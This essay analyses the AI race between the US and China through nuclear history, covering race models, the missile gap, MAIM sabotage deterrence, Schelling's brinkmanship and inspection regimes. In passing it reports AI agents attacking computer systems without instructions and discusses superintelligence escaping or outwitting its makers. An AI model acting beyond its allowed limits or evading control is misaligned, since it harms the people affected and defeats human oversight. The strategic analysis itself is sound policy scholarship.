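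The other result is that a close race is more dangerous under some conditions and less dangerous under others. Hatz's summary of the paper, which points to the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, covers only the first case. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that it isn't very capable. A close race is then more dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is neck and neck has no need to cheat and one who is far behind has given up, but a runner who is slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win.

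Export controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, but a gap could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how wide it is and how much each side fears losing. That complicates any advice about the controls. Only enmity has a consistent effect, since more of it never makes a race safer.

The Cold War provides some evidence that governments will accept a higher risk of unintended war to guard against a rival. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they couldn't reach him in time. Stafford and colleagues note that he knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a war.

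### Two races against rivals who had held back

States can also race against a rival that has stopped. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes two such cases, relying mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*.

The American bomb programme began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Many of the physicists who pressed for it had fled Europe. German scientists had discovered fission, and there seemed no reason to think Germany would fall behind. President Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, and it took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. According to Belfield, Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials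 and workers. The Americans produced their first chain reaction six months later. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, he left the American one. Belfield says that no other scientist resigned for this reason and that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat quiet about why he had left.

Fear of a "missile gap" grew after the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. A month later the Gaither Report, written for the American government, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest and thousands later in the decade. American planners feared that a force that size could destroy most American bombers before they took off, leaving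 little to retaliate with. Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, was so convinced of the danger that he didn't join its generous pension plan.

In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg realised that the Soviet Union had passed up its only chance to be able to disarm the United States. This undermined the belief that it was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, but the American build-up didn't slow.

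Belfield worries that AI researchers will one day back a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because they believe China has one. He advises them to check first, for example by tracking government spending, the location and use of computing power, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He also warns that secrecy can keep a mistake from being corrected. Rotblat's colleagues never heard his reasons, and the 1961 estimate was classified above Top Secret. Belfield imagined a programme costing 0.4% of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year. AI companies already spend several times as much on data centres, so anyone taking his advice now would be checking on a rival while already racing.

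Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first was that Belfield judges the scientists with hindsight. Nobody in 1940 could be sure that Germany would give up, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large programme. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", but he is more interested in the fact that the programmes continued after the facts were known. The second objection was that he had chosen two cases that suit his argument and given little space to errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to find out which mistake is more common. The two cases therefore show that fear alone can drive a race, but not how often it does. His estimates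 that the races brought forward the bomb by perhaps a decade and the missiles by around five years are guesses about what would have happened without the races.

His advice to gather information is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because that finding is an average over all possible leads. Most of the harm comes from teams that discover a rival close behind, while a team that learns it has a large lead acts more safely. In 1942 and 1961 the United States had a large lead and didn't know it, so good intelligence would probably have helped.

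### AI has no finishing line

Horowitz and Kahn object that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, while AI comes in degrees, so there is no moment of acquisition for a rival to fear. The objection is serious because, in the models, a loser who ends up with a slightly worse version of the same technology loses little, and *e* is low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. A technology whose value rises smoothly should therefore produce calmer races.

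But "either has it or doesn't" describes the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, not the arms race between the superpowers. After 1949 both had the bomb, and they competed over numbers and means of delivery. The missile gap was a fear about quantities, as was the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. Belfield reports that the Soviet Union only ever built 93 of the bomber in question, and that it couldn't reach the continental United States. A capability that comes in degrees can evidently drive a fierce race, as long as governments believe that enough of it would be decisive.

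In 1957 they could say exactly why, since enough Soviet missiles could have wiped out the bombers. Nobody has described a comparable threshold for AI as precisely, though Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that such systems' effects on international relations are very hard to predict, because the technology's path and societies' responses are both uncertain. Meanwhile, governments act on what they believe. A RAND model of the AGI race compares the benefits a country perceives in being first with the risks it perceives, and its results suggest that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. So the binary-value objection gives a good reason to expect less desperation over ordinary AI than over the bomb, but it doesn't refute the claim that fear of a rival's lead could produce a race.

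A related objection is to the phrase "arms race", which most of the security scholars in Hatz's review avoid for AI as a whole. Many prefer "technology race" and accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. They are right, and the distinction matters because the security dilemma covers only capabilities that threaten somebody. Americans are no less safe if Chinese hospitals use AI to read scans more accurately. But the same model can often serve both civilian and military purposes, and a rival may not be able to tell them apart. Fear may not be the only motive either. Hatz cites Barnhart, who uses the Space Race to argue that states also compete over technology for prestige.

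Defenders who base their case on how states behave have to accept that states behave the same way over other weapons. Belfield's other examples include the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, the largest in history. The Soviet Union expanded it partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, when President Nixon had in fact closed the American programme. The argument would work almost as well with pathogens or battleships as with nuclear weapons. The nuclear cases are among the best-documented examples of a general pattern of rivalry, but they can't show that AI will be as destructive as nuclear weapons.

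### Ferguson's second American monopoly

In June 2026 Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, compared the present to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he called the analogy "admittedly imperfect". In his comparison, Mythos is the equivalent of the bomb. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months, so for at least six months the United States would have a means of attacking computer systems that China lacked. Anthropic has also urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

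Ferguson then considers Beijing's position. President Truman held back during the American nuclear monopoly, but Xi Jinping has little reason to expect the same of the current administration. The longer China waits, the more it risks a disastrous cyberattack on its inferior systems, so Xi might prefer to move first. Taiwan would be the obvious target because of TSMC's chip factories. China might not need to invade. Ferguson cites Eyck Freymann's suggestion that it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and challenge the United States to resist. The war with Iran has also depleted American stocks of some munitions, which weakens deterrence. Ferguson thinks a crisis over Taiwan is much closer than most experts assume.

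His remedy is early arms control. He argues that the Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits until it had caught up, so the two sides reached no agreement on them until the 1970s. In his view, China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, and the United States should because its debts and its difficulties in the Persian Gulf leave it in no position for an uncontrolled arms race. He proposes that the two countries follow the pattern of the NPT and use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models at the level of Mythos from spreading.

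The years from 1945 to 1949 don't support the prediction about Taiwan very well. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable, and it responded by building its own bomb. Its blockade of West Berlin in 1948 resembles the customs scenario, but that dispute was over the future of Germany, and the blockade brought the Soviets no closer to a bomb. Taking TSMC would also do little to reduce the danger that Ferguson says would motivate China to take it. It would cut off the supply of new chips, but the United States would keep its existing models and data centres and have a stronger reason to use them.

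The same years are a problem for his remedy, because the Soviet Union was at its weakest when it rejected the Baruch Plan as a bid for lasting American dominance. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before those powers share an idea of what stability would mean. If they are right, being behind gives China a reason to refuse limits, at least those that would freeze the American lead. Ferguson could answer that a ban on spreading dangerous models to third parties needn't freeze the gap between the two leaders. That version of his proposal is more plausible than a cap on what each may build. It also partly resembles the "AI cartel" in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence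 Race and International Security* (2025), a collection whose authors otherwise argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement when he wrote. Trump and Xi then met at the White House in September and agreed to something more modest than Ferguson wanted. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that a new dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using the president's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council announced the same two things but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the quoted passages,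 neither country accepts a limit on the models it may build.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, and to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

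China has agreed only to talk, but it did so while it was behind, which supports Ferguson's argument. The communication channel could help if one government mistakes an accident for an attack. It does much less to ease the fear of falling behind, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

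## Deterrence and the risk of losing control in a crisis

Until they agreed to limit their missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on deterrence to keep the peace. Some people expect AI rivals to find it just as hard to agree on limits, and hope that deterrence can restrain them too. Their model is mutual assured destruction (MAD), so the comparison depends on what made MAD work.

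### The conditions of deterrence

Strategists traditionally call a rivalry stable when each side deters the other and neither has a reason to escalate during a conflict, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction work. The most basic is a retaliatory force that survives a first strike. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 20 could still destroy the attacker's largest cities, so the attack would be pointless. Leaders who know their weapons would survive can also wait to find out whether a warning is genuine, because they could still retaliate if it is.

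Deterrence also requires an attacker to expect retaliation. A government can see missiles approaching, knows who launched them, and can hit back with weapons the attacker cannot reliably intercept. Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so nobody has to argue about whether a rival has crossed the line. Warheads do nothing until people launch them, and both governments understand the situation in advance. An attacker who doubted any of this might hope to escape punishment.

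### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that a state building superintelligence could gain sole control of it and overwhelm its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project, so Hendrycks and colleagues predict that they will threaten to sabotage it. That threat may deter a government from trying to build superintelligence.

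The main target would be a project in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Hendrycks and his two colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it is the most likely route to superintelligence. A rival's threatened response would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other government a chance to back down. To keep the standoff under control, Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to explain their limits to each other, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and avoid hardening their AI projects against attack.

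Critics asked whether MAIM was a prediction or a proposal. Delaney says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it is both. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they think governments should make the resulting standoff more orderly. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, called the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence.

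MAIM resembles MAD in name more than in structure. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, at a project that may not have hurt anyone yet. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore object when critics fault MAIM for lacking features that only retaliation needs. They also point out that MAD has lasted although reality has often strained its assumptions.

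Their objection is fair, but it means that the relevant evidence is the record of attacks on nuclear programmes rather than the long peace under MAD, and that record gives less reason for confidence in MAIM. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was struck in June 2025, whereas the United States and China both have them. The United States did not bomb the Soviet programme even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that states will have more reason to attack next time, because a Soviet bomb threatened to end American superiority, which is less frightening than being at a rival's mercy. But that argument isn't evidence that they will attack.

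In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, under which neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, the data centre that gives a state the power its rival fears is also exposed to attack. A rival that destroys it may remove the danger, at least for a while, so each side has a reason to strike first.

### Seeing the danger and drawing the line

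A state that wants to stop a rival before it builds superintelligence has to know how close the rival is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. Intelligence agencies can track chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much and be undetectable by either measure. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model built with much less infrastructure than American companies used. Arnold imagines the United States mistaking chips that China has stockpiled for a national cloud service for a sign of a superintelligence project, and attacking without cause. It could also miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. If officials think that missing a breakthrough would be fatal, they will be tempted to attack when in doubt. Each side knows that the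 other is reasoning this way, which gives it another reason to attack first.

Nuclear tests were easier to detect than the first superintelligence would be. When the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further evidence, as Rehman recounts in his Modern War Institute essay. He expects no such trace from the first superintelligence, and he thinks people may take some time to agree that it exists.

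Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest AI projects are hard to hide, because their data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily and most AI companies have poor security. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a wrong estimate will do more harm if a government has a policy of attacking when danger seems close.

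Inspections would reduce the guesswork, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. David Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. A state can't threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. It could threaten to sabotage other targets instead, such as ordinary AI services, but that would look like blackmail and give the rival a reason to resist.

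Even with good information, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a violation. AI companies automate their research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Accounts of how far automation has gone already differ. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) quotes technologists who warned in July that "they could be close to automating AI research". Two months later, Kluth wrote that the industry had already entered a phase in which AI agents build their successors. A government that had promised to act at the threshold would have to decide which account to believe.

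Hendrycks and Khoja think that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly which intrusion would lead NATO to shoot, but Russia would probably go further if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

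These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, or about how much damage it will tolerate. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down or a jet crossed a border. With AI, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. Russia also gives up little by avoiding other countries' airspace, while a government that stays far below an uncertain AI threshold gives up progress it badly wants. Vagueness should therefore deter less with AI, though it might still make a government hesitate before an obvious leap in capability.

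### Whether sabotage would work, and what it might start

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival regret even a success. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. Abecassis notes that strategists often regard denial as the safer kind, but that it has to be nearly certain to work when the prize is very large. If a government values superintelligence at 100 times the cost of pursuing it, and would lose only that cost by failing, the project is worth trying unless rivals have more than a 99% chance of stopping it.

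Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make the related argument that a government threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, since giving it up would also mean losing it. This argument leaves out the money the government would waste on a sabotaged project and the risk that the conflict would spread. But those are punishments, and the more a deterrent depends on them, the less it resembles simple denial.

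Sabotage may only delay AI development. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. If a model is damaged, developers can return to an earlier saved version, and computing power is spread over many sites and owners. In tabletop exercises, where participants play the governments in an imagined crisis, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams covertly sabotage each other while both continued to develop AI, but more slowly. He has not yet seen sabotage stop development, though he admits that his sample is limited.

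Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day projects are more fragile than this, because they depend on hardware worth billions of dollars and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They also argue that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified everything and refused to talk, others would at least know its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original and more plausible. But a state that slows its rival has not deterred it, and two states doing this to each other for years would have many chances to miscalculate.

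The United States stated in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney infer that this might deter China from sabotage, since leaders in Beijing could prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Physical attacks would be even more dangerous. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise more favorable to MAIM, similarly warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation".

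Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race and that their proposals would reduce it. Governments that fear a rival's superintelligence may attack anyway, and agreed steps would give them something to try before a large strike. That is a real advantage if rivals can understand what each step means. But Hendrycks and Khoja also maintain that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with their idea that early attacks serve as messages. Anonymous sabotage might still delay a project, but it can't communicate a limit. An engineer who finds a failed training run may blame faulty hardware, and a government that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country or not know what the attacker objects to.

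In December 2025 Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the chain. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are one analyst's judgements. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back, so an error in the third estimate would also affect the second.

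Mazarr reads the same Cold War history and recommends nearly the opposite policy. He thinks peace held because each side was confident it could survive an attack and retaliate, so he wants governments to harden and disperse their AI infrastructure, promise not to attack each other's, and prepare society for AI-related disasters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such hardening because it would make AI infrastructure more difficult to sabotage.

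Mazarr's version is closer to what kept the nuclear peace. But he assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that no country will suddenly be able to dominate the rest. If recursive self-improvement did give one country that ability, protected data centres elsewhere might not help much. He reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, but acknowledges that a clear threshold could change this.

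### The threat that leaves something to chance

Two states that can each survive a first strike have trouble threatening each other over anything less than survival. A threat works only if the target thinks the other side might carry it out, as War on the Rocks explains, and carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can hit back would be irrational. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued that instead of threatening a deliberate war, a government can make a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which it does something that makes an accidental war slightly more likely and lets its rival decide whether to go on. He pictured two adversaries in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to light one, because both would burn, but either can behave in ways that make a fire more likely.

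This kind of threat is believable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government would lose 10 by giving way in a crisis and 1,000 in a catastrophe. It would never choose the catastrophe on purpose, but standing firm at a 0.5% risk of one has an expected loss of only 5, so it will stand firm, and its rival should expect it to. It breaks even at a risk of 1%. If the rival would lose only 4 by giving way, it should back down once the risk passes 0.4%. The crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk, which favours the side that has more to lose by giving way, or can appear to.

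Suppose the government faces ten such crises and stands firm in each at a 0.9% risk of catastrophe. Each decision looks sensible, because standing firm has an expected loss of 9 and giving way would mean a loss of 10. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.991^10, or about 91.4%, so the total risk of catastrophe is about 8.6%. By the government's own valuation, standing firm is still the better choice, because giving way ten times would have meant a loss of 100, while an 8.6% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of about 86.

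But this calculation counts only one government's losses. If a catastrophe means a loss of 5,000 for the whole world and giving way still means a loss of 10, the break-even risk drops to 0.2%, and the government should have backed down in every crisis. Nobody can measure a risk of 0.9% during a crisis, either. If the true risk was 2%, the chance of a catastrophe over ten crises is about 18%, and standing firm was a mistake each time even by the government's own standard. Surviving several crises might also make its leaders more confident, even though a government facing a 2% risk each time would usually survive several in a row.

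The stakes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe make this much more dangerous. If a government would lose 500 instead of 10 by letting a rival reach superintelligence, it will stand firm at any risk below 50%. It will do so even if the 500 is wrong, as long as it believes the figure. This is the strongest argument that we can learn something about AI from nuclear brinkmanship. It requires two governments that would each lose a great deal by yielding and a conflict that neither can fully control once it begins, so it applies even if AI doesn't work like a bomb.

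### Kluth's comparison with Chicken

Game theorists model such a contest as Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses. If both swerve, nobody wins but both are safe, and if neither swerves, they crash. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Players who face that dilemma repeatedly can settle into cooperation, and Kluth regards Cold War deterrence as an example.

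Kluth sees no comparable stability in AI. AI systems have advanced rapidly within a few months, and AI agents have already attacked other computer systems without instructions. President Trump believes that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing can't ease off without losing. Kluth adapts Schelling's image of a room full of gasoline by imagining matches that spark by themselves and build new matches. In his version of the game, a crash could mean human extinction.

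Kluth is right that nobody has established stable deterrence over AI, but he overstates the contrast with the Cold War. Schelling described the gasoline-filled room with nuclear rivals in mind. The superpowers could deter a deliberate attack and still frighten each other with the risk of an accidental one, so deterrence and the gasoline-filled room both describe the nuclear age.

Chicken also fits an AI race imperfectly. A driver who swerves is safe whatever the other driver does, but a country that stops building dangerous AI is still at risk because its rival may lose control of a system that harms everyone, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a government raises the risk to win a concession and can lower it once the rival gives way. The risk that an AI system escapes control comes from building the system and remains even if nobody is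 making a threat. A laboratory accident therefore would not be brinkmanship in Schelling's sense, though a dispute over sabotage would be.

Kluth acknowledges that the old games no longer apply when AI systems become players, since they don't necessarily share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. He ends with a more hopeful game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together and eat well for a long time, but if one goes off after a rabbit, the other gets nothing. Kluth uses the stag to represent benefits such as cures for diseases. Cooperation is easier here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a hunter who trusts the other has no reason to leave. The United States and China are in this position only if each would rather share the benefits than win alone, and Trump's remark suggests that he would rather win.

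### What carries over to superintelligence

In a November 2025 essay, Rehman takes a more measured view than Kluth or the defenders of MAIM. He thinks no other body of strategic thought deals as fully with mutual vulnerability, escalation and technological disruption as nuclear deterrence theory does. He expects policymakers to find much of value in its debates about MAD, limited war and graduated deterrence, in which a state matches its threats to the size of the provocation. He also includes the stability-instability paradox, the idea that rivals who feel sure of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. Given this paradox, one would expect covert sabotage between nuclear powers, and the players in Abecassis's exercises behaved accordingly.

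Rehman finds other parts of the comparison much weaker. Like Panda, he thinks AI's effects may build up slowly. Governments secure nuclear weapons mainly by controlling people, but they would also have to control a superintelligence that might outwit its makers. Cold War deterrence developed between governments that kept tight control of arsenals they could count. Private companies now own the likely targets, and in a crisis one of them might refuse to help its government or attack a foreign rival on its own initiative. The United States has not said which private laboratories it would treat as off limits to attack, so an adversary can't be sure how it would respond to an attack on one. Rehman suggests naming those laboratories in advance.

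Rehman also considers whether superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and analysis might reveal submarines and mobile missiles that now survive by staying hidden. But he expects AI to help the hiding side too, through decoys and false images, so the contest would speed up without either side gaining a lasting advantage. The resulting uncertainty could encourage both countries to build more weapons, but it could also make a first strike look too risky. Delaney also doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every warhead, and thinks dozens might survive. The Arms Control Association worries more about AI inside nuclear command systems, where it could leave commanders less time to judge a warning and tempt them to trust wrong assessments that the system gives with high confidence.

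If Rehman and Delaney are right, a country that falls behind in AI will still be protected by its nuclear weapons and will have less reason to gamble on sabotage. Nuclear deterrence would then be the most reliable restraint in an AI race. There is less reason to expect MAIM to be stable, because a rival's progress is hard to see, the limits are unclear, and attacking first may bring an advantage. The analogy therefore explains danger better than stability, and it provides a definite prediction, drawn from Schelling, that governments will accept greater risks the more they believe they would lose by giving way.

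## Dual use, copying and inspection

Besides relying on deterrence, governments managed nuclear weapons by negotiating treaties and setting up inspections to check compliance. People who propose an IAEA for AI have this record in mind. Critics reply that nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists grants that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and physical, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But it says nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" that AI lacks.

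Defenders of the comparison can answer that this objection sets AI, at the start of its history, against a nuclear order that took governments decades to build. Much of the evidence comes from *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay by Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna. She writes that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of that order as AI's future looks to policymakers now, and that several founders thought they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading. She also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop proliferation.

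The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes that the NPT took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same intervals would put an AI agency in 2034 and a treaty in 2047. So the absence of an AI treaty today proves very little. But this history is reassuring only if governments have that much time, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, think that AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

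### A line that diplomats had to draw

Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology came with no clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments had to negotiate one, and she writes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay.

Uranium enrichment is a good example of dual use. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are the lighter isotope that sustains a chain reaction. To make fuel for a typical power station, a plant has to raise that share to about 4% by removing about 825 of the other atoms (7 is 4% of 175). Reaching the 90% that bomb designers prefer requires removing only about 167 more. The count is rough, because a real plant also loses some of the atoms it wants. But a country that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material, and it can do the rest on the same kind of centrifuge.

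In 1974 India set off a nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India's description was more plausible then than it sounds now. The NPT, which India had not signed, promises countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and American engineers had spent years studying whether they could use them to dig harbours. In response to the Indian test, countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on stricter rules for their sales.

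The dispute with Iran was also about what level of enrichment to allow. Iran claimed a right under the NPT to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, while other governments wanted it to stop or to stay far below bomb grade. In 2015 negotiators settled on a limit of 3.67% for fifteen years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

So Röhrlich is right that the line did not come with the technology, and critics are wrong to say that it did. They have a better argument, which is that AI lacks a scale on which to negotiate a line. The parties to the Iranian talks disagreed about the right enrichment percentage, but they all understood the measure, and inspectors could check it. Negotiators on AI have no such measure, because nobody can reduce a model's skill with poisons by an agreed amount without affecting its skill with medicines. Hickey,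 whose work Hatz reviews, draws a similar lesson from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He argues that researchers need to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart before anyone can verify an agreement about them. If they succeeded, negotiators on AI would have something like the scale used for uranium.

### A technology with many uses

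Horowitz and Kahn's objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, while fission is not, also depends partly on hindsight. The founders of nuclear control believed they were dealing with an immensely useful technology, and they built their bargain around sharing it. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA and offered to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich, the speech was also meant to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks and to turn public attention from military to peaceful uses. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people would one day have electricity "too cheap to meter".

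But the objection is mainly about what countries would lose by accepting restrictions, and on that point it is strong. Nuclear power turned out to be one of several ways to make electricity, and a country that gives up enrichment can still buy reactor fuel abroad, so it loses rather little. Giving up advanced AI would deprive a country of something that its hospitals, banks and armed forces all want. Nearly every state has joined the NPT, but that doesn't show that they would accept equally broad limits on AI. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs adds that governments would find it hard even to agree on which of AI's many dangers to tackle first.

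Some critics therefore want to drop the nuclear model altogether. Horowitz and Kahn think it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* places AGI among information technologies and recommends studying how states managed, or failed, to control those. This approach seems sensible for most uses of AI, but it is less helpful with a model that can find flaws in the software every sector uses, because a hospital regulator and a bank regulator would each be responsible for a small part of the same danger. The general-purpose objection is strong against an NPT for AI as a whole, but much weaker against limits on the few most dangerous systems.

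### The companies that built the bomb

Private companies did more to make the bomb than critics usually mention when they contrast a government weapon with corporate AI. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one of the plants that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and Union Carbide ran another.

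But the contractors did not own what they made. The government paid for the plants and was the only customer, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of fissile material in the United States. Ankit Panda observes in his paper for the Federation of American Scientists that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms are central to developing, making and distributing compute.

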